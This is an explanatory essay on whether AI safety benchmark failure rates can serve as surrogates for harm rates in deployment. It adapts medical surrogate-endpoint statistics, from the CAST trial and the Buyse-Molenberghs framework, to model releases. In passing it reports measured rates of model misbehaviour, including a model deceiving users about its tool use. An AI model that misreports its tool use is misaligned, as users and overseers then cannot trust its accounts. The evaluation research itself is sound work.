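# Benchmark scores as surrogates for deployment harm, and what evaluation noise does to the evidence

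## What is a surrogate measure, and why would anyone want one for deployment harm?

A surrogate measure is something people measure in place of the outcome they care about, because it is faster, cheaper or safer to obtain. For example, regulators approve drugs meant to prevent strokes because they lower blood pressure. AI companies make a similar substitution when they test a model on a set of prompts before release and treat the result as a sign of how much harm it will do once people use it. Medicine has used surrogates for decades, and some have failed badly. The standard example comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) of the late 1980s.

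### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. Survivors may then have ventricular extra beats, in which a lower chamber contracts before it has had time to fill. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts that doctors wanted to suppress these beats because they can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a disordered rhythm in which the heart no longer pumps blood. Having more than ten extra beats per hour after a heart attack also strongly predicts sudden death, according to *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), a reference entry by the Biomarker Working Group of the FDA and NIH, the US drug regulator and medical research agency. Doctors therefore had a mechanism and a correlation, but no randomised trial showing that patients lived longer when a drug removed the beats.

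The CAST investigators tested three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, in survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. They first gave each patient a drug and recorded the heart rhythm. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients, and in 1,727 of them (75%) one of the drugs had suppressed the extra beats. Only these patients entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to continue the drug or receive a placebo, so the drugs had already succeeded on the surrogate in every randomised patient.

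The *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, totalled 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch's summary of the final analysis gives 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs (432 on encainide, 323 on flecainide) and 26 among 743 on placebo. *A perspective on surrogate endpoints in controlled clinical trials*, a 2004 statistical review by Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues, puts the rise in overall mortality at more than threefold. That ratio fits the arrhythmic events, but deaths from all causes rose about two and a half times.

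Investigators tested the third drug, moricizine, in a separate trial, CAST-II, with 1,325 patients. They ended it early too, because moricizine caused excess deaths in the first 14 days of treatment. The evidence of longer-term harm is much weaker. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

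When the final analysis appeared, it was still unknown how encainide and flecainide killed patients, but the statistical lesson does not depend on the mechanism. Patients with more extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and that remained true after the trial. This correlation did not imply that a drug that reduced extra beats would also reduce sudden deaths, because a drug can affect the heart in several ways and counting extra beats detects only some of them. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group therefore treats a correlation across individuals as necessary but not sufficient for a surrogate.

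Many surrogates work. The same group accepts lower blood pressure as a surrogate for fewer strokes and heart attacks, and less HIV genetic material in the blood as a surrogate for control of the disease. It also lists surrogates for harm, which are closest to the case of AI. One is a lengthened QTc interval on the electrocardiogram, which drug developers use to predict a dangerous arrhythmia before anyone has suffered it.

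### The terms, in medicine and in AI

The FDA-NIH group's *Glossary* (2016) defines a surrogate endpoint as one used in a trial in place of a direct measure of patients' survival, symptoms or ability to function. The outcome it replaces is the true endpoint. In CAST, the surrogate was the rate of extra heartbeats and the true endpoint was death. US regulators grade surrogates by strength of evidence, from "candidate" through "reasonably likely" to "validated", and a company can win approval on a validated surrogate without a further study of the clinical benefit. The formal criteria for a valid surrogate are statistical and require more than a plausible mechanism.

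For an AI model, the true endpoint is harm in deployment, and the candidate surrogate is a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks and a rule for scoring what the model does with them. Safety benchmarks often yield a failure rate, the percentage of prompts on which the model produced something it should not have. A grader decides which outputs count as failures. The grader can be a person, but is now more often another language model with written instructions. A release is one model version put into use. The deployment harm rate is how often a released model produces a defined harm, or an output judged harmful, per unit of real use.

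Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured harm rates for several of OpenAI's models. They had a language model grade replies from real ChatGPT conversations and counted the flagged replies per 100,000. Their categories ranged from harassment and sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. A flagged reply is a softer endpoint than a death, because it may have hurt nobody and the grader may have labelled it wrongly. The harm rate therefore needs some of the same scrutiny as the benchmark.

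### Why developers and regulators want a surrogate

No one can observe a model's harm rate until people use the model, and by then the harm has already reached users. A developer can still patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, points out that no one can recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download, after its release. A developer can run a benchmark before release and again after every change to the model.

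Many decisions already rely on benchmark results. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, found that static benchmarks are used in release criteria, marketing materials, procurement guidelines and policy debate, and argued that they are poorly suited to showing how safe a system is in real use. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards, a problem it calls an "evaluation gap". NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments on draft guidance in early 2026 and, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for such tests as only beginning to emerge.

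Harm is also rare, which makes it hard to measure even after release. For GPT-5.4, a model that OpenAI released in March 2026, Williams and colleagues found 3.7 replies per 100,000 that broke the rules on self-harm. A reviewer who read 10,000 replies would expect to find less than one. OpenAI's benchmark for the same category consists of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. GPT-5.4 failed 1.3% of the time on that benchmark, or about 13 times per thousand prompts. Using difficult prompts gives the developer many more failures per hour of grading, but the resulting rate doesn't directly measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, where it was about 350 times less frequent. Such a benchmark can serve as a surrogate only if its failure rate and the harm rate rise and fall together from one release to another.

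Williams and colleagues also developed an alternative to the benchmark. This method replays past conversations with the new model before release and grades the replies. It is also a surrogate, and it too is limited when failures are rare. According to OpenAI's plain-language account, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method cannot assess behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

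A regulator has a further reason to want a surrogate, because the developer holds the records of real use. The conversations are private, and outside auditors cannot sample them without the company's cooperation. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that the evaluator with the best access to the evidence may be the least independent of the result. An outsider can run a benchmark on any publicly available model. If the benchmark were known to track harm, a regulator could check a developer's safety claims without asking for its logs.

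### The statistics, with five invented releases

We can check whether a benchmark tracks harm by comparing its failure rates with harm rates across releases. Suppose a developer has put out five releases and has both rates for each. The figures are invented. The last three columns give each figure's distance from its column's mean and the product of the two distances.

| Release | Benchmark failure rate (%) | Harm rate per 100,000 conversations | Benchmark: distance from mean | Harm: distance from mean | Product |
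|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 20 | −4 | −10 | 40 |
| B | 6 | 10 | −2 | −20 | 40 |
| C | 8 | 40 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 30 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 12 | 50 | +4 | +20 | 80 |
| Mean | 8 | 30 | | | |

Every figure in the second and third columns is an estimate. Release C failed 32 of 400 prompts, or 8%, but another 400 prompts of the same kind might have given 7% or 10%. The true value is the failure rate over an unlimited supply of such prompts, and estimation error is the gap between the estimate and the true value. Nobody can know the error in a particular estimate without knowing the true value, but its typical size can be calculated. This is the standard error, which is how much the estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the measurement many times with fresh samples. For a proportion *p* from a sample of *n*, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For release C, that is √(0.08 × 0.92/400),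 or about 1.4 percentage points.

The same formula works for harm. If the developer graded 100,000 conversations with release C and found 40 harmful ones, the standard error is about 6.3 per 100,000, since for rare events it is close to the square root of the count. An interval of two standard errors either side of an estimate captures the true value about 95% of the time, and here it runs from roughly 27 to 53. Comparisons between releases are even less certain, because both estimates contribute error. Release D's estimate is 30 per 100,000, which is 10 lower than release C's, but the standard error of that difference is 8.4, too large to tell from these data which release is safer.

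Variance measures how far the figures in a column spread around their mean. It is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of releases. The variance is 40/4 = 10 for the benchmark column and 1,000/4 = 250 for the harm column. Part of the harm variance is error. With 100,000 graded conversations per release, sampling alone would produce a variance of about 30, even if every release had the same true harm rate of 30.

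Covariance measures whether two columns tend to rise and fall together. To calculate it, we multiply each release's two distances, add the products and again divide by four, which gives 160/4 = 40. A positive covariance means that releases above average on one measure tend to be above average on the other. Its size is hard to interpret because it depends on the units, so statisticians divide it by the square root of the product of the two variances to get the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. Here the correlation is 40/√(10 × 250) = 0.8.

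The square of the correlation, R-squared, is 0.64 here. The straight line that best fits the five releases adds 4 harmful conversations per 100,000 for each extra percentage point of benchmark failure. It predicts harm rates of 14, 22, 30, 38 and 46, and the squares of its errors add up to 360. Ignoring the benchmark and predicting the mean of 30 for every release would give a total of 1,000. The line's total is 64% lower, so the benchmark accounts for 64% of the variation in harm across these releases.

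With only five releases, an R-squared of 0.64 is not strong evidence that benchmark scores and harm are related. If they were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would still arise by chance about one time in ten. The calculation also doesn't distinguish real differences between releases from estimation errors, and the errors in the two columns may be related. For example, if the same grader marks both the benchmark answers and the live conversations, and is too strict with the style of one release, both of that release's figures will be too high.

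Before relying on a benchmark in place of the harm rate, analysts therefore need to know whether it predicts harm from one release to the next well enough to act on. They also need to know whether noise in the two sets of estimates could hide a real relationship or make one appear where none exists.

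## How does the Buyse-Molenberghs framework test a surrogate?

The statisticians Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and their colleagues test a surrogate by comparing trials. If treatments that change the surrogate more also reliably change the true endpoint more across trials, the effect on the surrogate can stand in for the effect on the endpoint. The framework is largely a response to the failure of earlier attempts to validate a surrogate from a single trial.

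Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, applied those methods to a trial of interferon-α for age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which patients progressively lose their sight. Patients read letters from a chart at the start, after six months and after a year. The true endpoint was sight at one year. If sight at six months had been a valid surrogate, later trials could have been half as long.

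### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). He called a measure a surrogate if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. With *S* for the surrogate, *T* for the true endpoint and *Z* for the treatment, the definition is:

*f*(*S* | *Z*) = *f*(*S*) if and only if *f*(*T* | *Z*) = *f*(*T*)

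Here *f*(*S*) is the distribution of the surrogate among all patients, and *f*(*S* | *Z*) is its distribution among patients on a given treatment. The left equation means that the treatment has no effect on the surrogate, and the right one means that it has no effect on the endpoint.

One trial cannot establish this, because the definition concerns whether two tests agree over many trials, and a single trial supplies one pair of results. Analysts have therefore used four working criteria, which Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, review:

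1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true endpoint.
3. The surrogate and the true endpoint are associated.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the true endpoint does not depend on the treatment: *f*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = *f*(*T* | *S*).

The main idea, in the fourth criterion, is that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. If that had been true in CAST, patients with fewer extra heartbeats would have died less often, whichever drug they took.

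These criteria are hard to apply. Analysts check the first two with significance tests, so a trial that finds no significant effect cannot be used for validation, even if the surrogate and the endpoint agreed perfectly. A trial large enough to show an effect on the true endpoint did not need a surrogate. The fourth criterion requires showing that treatment has no remaining effect on the endpoint after adjusting for the surrogate, but a small trial may miss an effect that exists. Buyse and Molenberghs also showed that the criteria match Prentice's definition only when both measures are yes-or-no outcomes.

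The eye trial illustrates these difficulties. Buyse and Molenberghs first counted the patients who had lost a given number of lines on the chart.

| | Placebo (103 patients) | Interferon-α (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost two or more lines by six months (surrogate) | 38 (37%) | 47 (54%) |
| Lost three or more lines by one year (true endpoint) | 39 (38%) | 47 (54%) |

Patients on interferon-α did worse than those on placebo. At six months the odds of having lost sight were 47 to 40 on the drug and 38 to 65 on placebo, an odds ratio of 2.01, and at one year the odds ratio was 1.93. Patients who had lost sight by six months had 19 times the odds of having lost it at one year. All three associations were statistically significant. Adjusting for the surrogate reduced the odds ratio between treatment and endpoint from 1.93 to 1.44, which was no longer significant (*p* = 0.34), so the surrogate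 met all four criteria. But 1.44 is still noticeably above 1, the value for no remaining effect, and 190 patients are too few to distinguish 1.44 from 1.

Buyse and colleagues later analysed the same trial using the number of letters each patient could read. This time the treatment had no significant effect at six months (*p* = 0.31) or one year (*p* = 0.22), so the procedure had to stop without a result. The result of the test therefore depended on whether the analysts counted patients or letters.

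Prentice did not expect many measures to meet his criteria. Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues (2004), in *Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm*, quote his later remark that he had proposed them "not to encourage their adoption in any particular setting" but to stress how rarely an early measure gives direct information about a later one.

### The proportion explained and the relative effect

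In 1992 Laurence Freedman and two colleagues suggested estimating the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains, instead of testing the fourth criterion. If *β* is the effect of treatment on the true endpoint and *β*\* is the effect that remains after adjustment for the surrogate, the proportion explained is (*β* − *β*\*)/*β*, which would equal 1 for a perfect surrogate.

For the eye trial, the treatment effects, measured as log odds ratios, are 0.66 before adjustment and 0.36 after, so the proportion explained is 0.30/0.66, or 45%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −30% to 435%. Buyse and Molenberghs calculated that with ten times as many patients and the same percentages, the interval would still run from 22% to 75%. The interval is so wide because the formula divides by the treatment effect on the true endpoint, which is usually small and poorly known when people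 want a surrogate.

The measure is not really a proportion either. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, report a value of 134% for a set of ovarian cancer trials and −94% for a schizophrenia trial. They also show that it mixes three separate quantities:

proportion explained = *λ* × *ρ* × *α*/*β*

In this formula *α* is the effect of treatment on the surrogate. Among patients on the same treatment, *ρ* is the correlation between surrogate and endpoint, and *λ* is the endpoint's standard deviation divided by the surrogate's. Suppose a treatment shifts both measures by the same amount, and within each treatment group the surrogate determines the endpoint exactly, but the endpoint's standard deviation is half the surrogate's. The proportion explained is then 50%, even though the endpoint can be predicted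 without error from a patient's surrogate value and treatment.

Buyse and Molenberghs proposed separating two of these quantities. The relative effect, *β*/*α*, is the effect on the endpoint for each unit of effect on the surrogate. The adjusted association is how strongly the surrogate and the endpoint are associated among patients on the same treatment. In the eye trial, the relative effect was 0.94 (interval 0.20 to 3.15), and the adjusted association was an odds ratio of 18.5 (interval 8.9 to 38.8).

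The trial therefore gave good evidence that patients who had lost sight at six months would also have poor sight at one year, but very little about how a drug's effect at six months relates to its effect at one year. A surrogate is used to predict the second effect from the first. All 190 patients contribute to the estimate of the association, but the trial supplies only one pair of treatment effects. To predict the result of another trial from the relative effect, analysts must assume that *β*/*α* is the same for every treatment, which amounts to drawing a line through zero and a single point.

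### The surrogate paradox

Even a perfect association among patients cannot make up for the missing trials. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) demonstrates this with a diagram; the following example uses invented numbers. Suppose each patient's harm is exactly twice the surrogate on placebo and three times the surrogate on a drug. The correlation is perfect in both groups, but if the drug lowers the average surrogate from 10 to 8, average harm rises from 20 to 24.

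Statisticians call this a surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can arise when the surrogate counts dangerous and harmless things together. For example, some bowel polyps turn into cancer and others never would. In the table, also invented, a drug prevents many harmless polyps but slightly increases the number of dangerous ones, a fifth of which become cancer.

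| Per 1,000 patients | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with polyps (surrogate) | 400 | 250 |
| Patients with dangerous polyps | 100 | 130 |
| Patients with cancer (true endpoint) | 20 | 26 |

In both groups only patients with polyps get cancer, so polyps predict cancer well. The drug reduces polyps by more than a third but increases cancer by 30%.

A treatment can also harm patients in a way that the surrogate does not measure. Hormone therapy after the menopause lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease. But a randomised trial found that oestrogen plus progestin caused more cardiac events than placebo.

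Prentice's fourth criterion would exclude both invented examples, because it requires the relation between surrogate and endpoint to be the same with and without the treatment. But it does not exclude every case of the paradox. If harm rises steeply at high values of the surrogate, a drug that lowers the surrogate a little in most patients and raises it a lot in a few can lower the average surrogate and still increase average harm. A single trial also cannot establish that the criterion holds, so analysts need data on both measures from several treatments or several groups of patients.

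### The two-stage model

Buyse and colleagues (2000) built their framework on data from many trials. In the first stage, analysts estimate the effect of treatment on both measures within each trial. For patient *j* in trial *i*, the two regressions are:

*S*ᵢⱼ = *μ*ᵢ + *α*ᵢ*Z*ᵢⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

*T*ᵢⱼ = *ν*ᵢ + *β*ᵢ*Z*ᵢⱼ + *η*ᵢⱼ

*Z* is 0 for patients on the standard treatment or placebo and 1 for patients on the new one. The intercepts *μ*ᵢ and *ν*ᵢ are therefore the average values of the surrogate and the endpoint without the new treatment, and *α*ᵢ and *β*ᵢ are the treatment's effects on them. The residuals *ε*ᵢⱼ and *η*ᵢⱼ are how far a patient's surrogate and endpoint differ from the average for patients on the same treatment in the same trial. The model allows the residuals to correlate because a patient who does unusually well on the surrogate may also do unusually well on the endpoint.

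This correlation, squared, gives the individual-level R-squared:

R²(individual) = Cov(*ε*, *η*)² / [Var(*ε*) × Var(*η*)]

The second stage treats the trials as a sample. Each trial has its own four values *μ*ᵢ, *ν*ᵢ, *α*ᵢ and *β*ᵢ, which vary around four overall means *μ*, *ν*, *α* and *β*. The model assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution, and a covariance matrix called *D* describes how they vary together:

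| *D* | *μ*ᵢ | *ν*ᵢ | *α*ᵢ | *β*ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *μ*ᵢ | Var(*μ*ᵢ) | Cov(*μ*ᵢ, *ν*ᵢ) | Cov(*μ*ᵢ, *α*ᵢ) | Cov(*μ*ᵢ, *β*ᵢ) |
| *ν*ᵢ | | Var(*ν*ᵢ) | Cov(*ν*ᵢ, *α*ᵢ) | Cov(*ν*ᵢ, *β*ᵢ) |
| *α*ᵢ | | | Var(*α*ᵢ) | Cov(*α*ᵢ, *β*ᵢ) |
| *β*ᵢ | | | | Var(*β*ᵢ) |

The empty cells mirror the filled ones. The bottom right-hand corner matters most, because it describes how the effects on the surrogate and on the endpoint vary from trial to trial. In the simpler version of the model, the trial-level R-squared is:

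R²(trial) = Cov(*α*ᵢ, *β*ᵢ)² / [Var(*α*ᵢ) × Var(*β*ᵢ)]

This is the share of the variation in true effects on the endpoint that true effects on the surrogate explain. The full version also uses *μ*ᵢ as a predictor, in case the treatment effect varies with the starting level of untreated patients. If **M** is the 2 × 2 covariance matrix of *μ*ᵢ and *α*ᵢ, and **c** holds their covariances with *β*ᵢ, then R²(trial) = **c**ᵀ**M**⁻¹**c** / Var(*β*ᵢ).

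Neither formula requires the treatments to work. A treatment could have an average effect of zero on both measures and the surrogate could still be perfect, provided that the effects on the two measures rose and fell together from trial to trial. But the true effects must differ between trials. Otherwise Var(*α*ᵢ) and Var(*β*ᵢ) would be zero and the trial-level R-squared would be undefined.

The framework's developers have not always agreed on how much the individual level matters. In 2000 Buyse and colleagues required both R-squared values to be close to 1, and thought that a measure with a low individual-level value was unlikely to be a good surrogate even if its trial-level value were 1. In 2004 Alonso and colleagues, including Buyse and Molenberghs, wrote that a measure could be poor for individuals and still very promising for trials. They saw no need to calculate the individual-level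 value when the only aim is to predict a treatment's effect in a new trial. The later position fits the arithmetic better, because *ε* and *η* do not enter the trial-level formula.

### Predicting a new trial

Suppose a new trial has measured only the surrogate and found an effect of *α*₀. In the simpler version of the model, the predicted effect on the true endpoint and the variance around that prediction are:

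predicted effect = *β* + [Cov(*α*ᵢ, *β*ᵢ) / Var(*α*ᵢ)] × (*α*₀ − *α*)

variance = (1 − R²(trial)) × Var(*β*ᵢ)

The prediction is a point on a straight line fitted to the earlier trials, and the line need not pass through zero. Buyse and colleagues checked such predictions on the ovarian cancer data, with time to cancer progression as the surrogate and survival as the endpoint. They fitted the model to centres in two large trials and used it to predict the treatment's effect on survival in a third trial of 274 patients. In that trial, the treatment's effect on log time to progression was 0.25, an increase of about 28% in the time itself. The model predicted an effect on log survival of 0.17, close to the observed 0.14. But the prediction had a standard error of 0.13, so it could not rule out that the treatment had no effect on survival.

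That standard error is larger than the variance formula alone would give. *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) divides the uncertainty of a prediction into three parts. The first comes from measuring the surrogate in the new trial, and shrinks if that trial recruits more patients. The second comes from estimating the line and *D* from earlier trials, and shrinks if there are more of them. The third is the variance in the formula above, which more data does not reduce.

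Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse used this uncertainty to define a practical measure, the surrogate threshold effect. This is the smallest effect on the surrogate needed to predict, with stated confidence, a nonzero effect on the true endpoint. On a graph, it is where the edge of the prediction interval crosses zero. If no plausible treatment could have an effect that large, the surrogate is useless in practice, whatever its R-squared.

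Ten trials of chemotherapy for advanced colorectal cancer, with 3,089 patients in total, illustrate the calculation. Burzykowski's *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints* lists each trial's effect on overall survival and on the surrogate, progression-free survival, which is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Each effect is minus the logarithm of a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which two groups reach an event. Zero therefore means no effect, and larger numbers are better. The variance of the ten effects is 0.1717 for progression-free survival and 0.1256 for overall survival, and their covariance is 0.1413. The trial-level R-squared is therefore 0.1413²/(0.1717 × 0.1256), or 0.93, and the slope of the line is 0.1413/0.1717, or 0.82.

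The trials scatter around this line with a standard deviation of about 0.10. If we knew the line exactly, a 95% prediction interval would extend 0.20 either side of it, and an effect on the surrogate of about 0.24 would predict some survival benefit. Because only ten trials determine the line, the required effect rises to about 0.30, a 26% cut in the rate of progression or death. Three of the ten trials passed this threshold and a fourth fell just short. Even with an R-squared of 0.93, most of these trials could not have shown a survival benefit through the surrogate alone.

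### Errors in the estimated effects

The calculation above treats each trial's effects as exact, but they are estimates from a limited number of patients. Both variables used to fit the line therefore contain error. The formulas for R-squared refer to the true effects, so a correlation between estimated effects is a different quantity.

The eye trial shows how large the gap can be. Buyse and colleagues had only this one trial, so they treated its centres as separate trials. Of the 42 centres, 36 had patients on both treatments. These 36 had 183 patients in all, with between 2 and 18 in each. For each centre, the researchers estimated the effect of interferon-α on the number of letters patients could read at six months and at one year, then regressed one set of effects on the other. The R-squared was 0.48 at the individual level and 0.69 at the trial level. They judged both too low for sight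 at six months to be a reliable surrogate for sight at one year.

But five patients are too few to estimate a drug's effect precisely. The published standard error for the whole trial implies that, among patients on the same treatment, the change at six months had a standard deviation of about 13 letters. In a centre with three patients on one treatment and two on the other, the estimated effect would therefore have a standard error of about 12 letters. Even if interferon-α had the same effect everywhere, 36 such estimates would spread over roughly 50 letters, the full width of the axis on which Buyse and colleagues plotted the actual estimates.

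The errors at six months and at one year are also related, because both estimates come from the same patients. If patients on interferon-α at one centre happen to do badly for reasons unrelated to the drug, both of the centre's estimated effects will be too low. If there were no real differences between centres, the correlation between the estimated effects would equal the correlation between patients' residuals, and the trial-level R-squared would be about 0.48. The observed 0.69 should therefore be compared with 0.48 rather than zero.

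Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) point out that a hierarchical model, which fits both stages at once, automatically accounts for errors in the estimated effects, while a separate regression on the first-stage estimates does not. Burzykowski warns that the correlation between estimated effects may be biased, and that when the true endpoint is rare, it can reflect the correlation between the errors instead of the correlation between the true effects. For the ten colorectal trials, his adjustment for estimation error raised R-squared from 0.93 to 0.98.

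Fitting both stages at once often fails. Buyse and colleagues simulated 500 datasets for each of several designs, with ten patients per trial. With 50 trials and large differences between them, the fitting procedure converged every time. With ten trials and small differences, it converged in only 44% of cases. The procedure can also converge on a wrong answer. When Molenberghs and colleagues (2008) fitted the full model to the eye data, it gave a trial-level R-squared of 0.999. They rejected this figure because the estimated matrix *D* was close to singular, a sign that the data held too little information to estimate all its entries. Many analysts therefore use the plain second-stage regression, sometimes giving larger trials more weight.

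### Cut-offs for the trial-level correlation

Some regulators and health insurers use fixed limits to decide whether a surrogate is good enough. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefit of treatments, set out such limits for cancer trials in 2011. It regards a surrogate as valid if the whole 95% confidence interval for the trial-level correlation is at or above 0.85, and as not valid if the whole interval is at or below 0.7. Otherwise, validity is unclear, though a surrogate threshold effect may still support a conclusion. The two limits correspond to R-squared values of about 0.72 and 0.49.

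Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) give trial-level results for five datasets, most of which use centres or investigators as the units. The square roots of these results can be compared with IQWiG's limits, although most of the surrogates are not for cancer. For schizophrenia, the surrogate is a 30-item symptom scale and the endpoint is a doctor's overall rating.

| Data | Trial-level R-squared (95% interval) | Correlation (95% interval) | Result under IQWiG's limits |
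|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer | 0.94 (0.91 to 0.97) | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.98) | Valid |
| Schizophrenia, single trial | 0.70 (0.44 to 0.96) | 0.84 (0.66 to 0.98) | Unclear |
| Eye disease | 0.69 (0.52 to 0.86) | 0.83 (0.72 to 0.93) | Unclear |
| Colorectal cancer, two trials | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.72) | 0.75 (0.64 to 0.85) | Unclear |
| Schizophrenia, five trials | 0.56 (0.43 to 0.68) | 0.75 (0.66 to 0.82) | Unclear |

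Only the ovarian cancer surrogate passes, and it saves little time, because patients usually die within months of the cancer progressing. None of the others fails outright. Intervals this wide nearly always overlap the middle range, so the limits mostly show that the data are insufficient.

Molenberghs and colleagues (2008) resist fixed limits, arguing that clinical and other judgement will always play a part in adopting a surrogate. Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014) repeat the point in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*. Their own results give good reason for caution, because R-squared depends heavily on choices unrelated to the surrogate's quality.

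One such choice is the unit of analysis. For the five schizophrenia trials, Molenberghs and colleagues (2008) obtained values between about 0.54 and 0.67 when they grouped patients by investigator, and between 0.74 and 0.99 when they grouped them by trial. These ranges leave out the fits they considered unreliable. They warn that a regression on five points can give R-squared values that are too high. The scale of measurement also matters. When Alonso and colleagues reduced the eye data to yes-or-no outcomes, the trial-level R-squared fell from 0.69 to 0.38.

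R-squared also depends on how much treatment effects vary across trials. It compares the prediction errors with the total spread of effects, so adding one trial with an extreme result can raise it sharply without improving the other predictions. The colorectal data contain such a trial, with only 148 patients. Its effects were 1.39 on progression-free survival and 1.19 on overall survival, about three times as large as the next largest. Excluding it lowers R-squared from 0.93 to 0.55 for the remaining nine trials. On the point estimate alone, this would move the surrogate from well above IQWiG's upper limit to the middle range.

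Finally, a correlation describes only the treatments in the trials used to estimate it. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart attacks, so a set of statin trials could give cholesterol a high trial-level R-squared. Hormone therapy also lowers cholesterol, so a line fitted to the statin trials would have predicted fewer cardiac events, but there were more. Buyse and colleagues call applying the correlation to a new kind of treatment a "leap of faith" that rests mainly on biological knowledge. A higher R-squared cut-off would not make this safer.

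## What plays the part of trial, treatment and outcome when the framework is applied to AI models?

Each change from one release to the next corresponds to a trial, with the old release as the placebo and the new one as the drug. The effect on the surrogate, *α*ᵢ, is the change in the benchmark failure rate, and the effect on the true endpoint, *β*ᵢ, is the change in the deployment harm rate. The trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in true harm changes that true benchmark changes explain. The patient has no clear counterpart, and the other parts fit only loosely.

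### Releases in place of trials

Few series of releases are long enough to be useful. Williams and colleagues studied four deployments in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, which give three changes. *The Moving Target* (2026) tracks benchmark scores across three generations of four lines of open-source chat models, which gives eight changes in the surrogate. Even the ten colorectal cancer trials were few enough for one to dominate the result.

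The framework compares changes between releases, and comparing levels can give a different answer. Across the five invented releases A to E, the benchmark failure rate and the harm rate had a correlation of 0.8. If the developer released them in alphabetical order, the failure rate rose by 2 points each time, while the harm rate changed by −10, +30, −10 and +20 per 100,000. The correlation between these changes is undefined because the failure rate always changed by the same amount. If the order was A, C, B, E, D, the failure rate changed by +4, −2, +6 and −2 points, the harm rate changed by +20, −30, +40 and −20 per 100,000, and the correlation between the changes is 0.99.

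Successive changes also overlap. Each medical trial has its own control group, but release C is the new model in one comparison and the old model in the next. If sampling error makes C's measured harm rate 10 too high, the measured change from B to C is 10 too high and the change from C to D is 10 too low. When every release has the same standard error, the errors in neighbouring changes have a correlation of −0.5. Comparing every release with the oldest one still leaves the errors correlated, because all the changes then share the oldest release's error. The two-stage model treats trials as independent, so using it on a chain of releases would give a wrong estimate of how much evidence the chain contains.

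The largest loss in applying the framework to AI models is random assignment, which in a trial makes the two groups alike apart from the treatment. A developer that moves all its users to a new release can only compare harm rates before and after, and other things change in between. Williams and colleagues mention world events, new third-party tools and seasonal patterns, all of which alter what people ask. Developers also revise safeguards and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

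These influences can be as large as the effect of the release. Across 20 categories of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found that the median variation was greater within a single deployment than between adjacent deployments. In the categories that varied most, the differences between deployments were greater. Updates to the system prompt complicate this comparison, and sampling error may account for some of the variation.

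The researchers also measured the effect of changes in users' conversations alone. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from GPT-5.2's time and from its own time in the same test environment. The rate of misbehaviour differed between the two sets by a factor of about 2.5 in the worst category. By comparison, the total change in the rate in live traffic from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was smaller than a factor of 1.5 in nine of the 20 categories.

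A developer can get a control group by running an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version during the same weeks. The developer can also replay the same conversations with both models. Replaying keeps the users constant, but it tests only the next reply and doesn't show how people would have adapted to the new model.

### Prompts and users in place of patients

In the eye trial, each patient supplied one reading at six months and another at one year. Benchmark scores and harm rates can't be paired this way. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to software built on language models, and points out that the benchmark scores outputs while the outcome describes users. Without such pairs, nobody can match the residuals *ε* and *η*, so the individual-level R-squared does not exist and Prentice's fourth criterion can't be tested.

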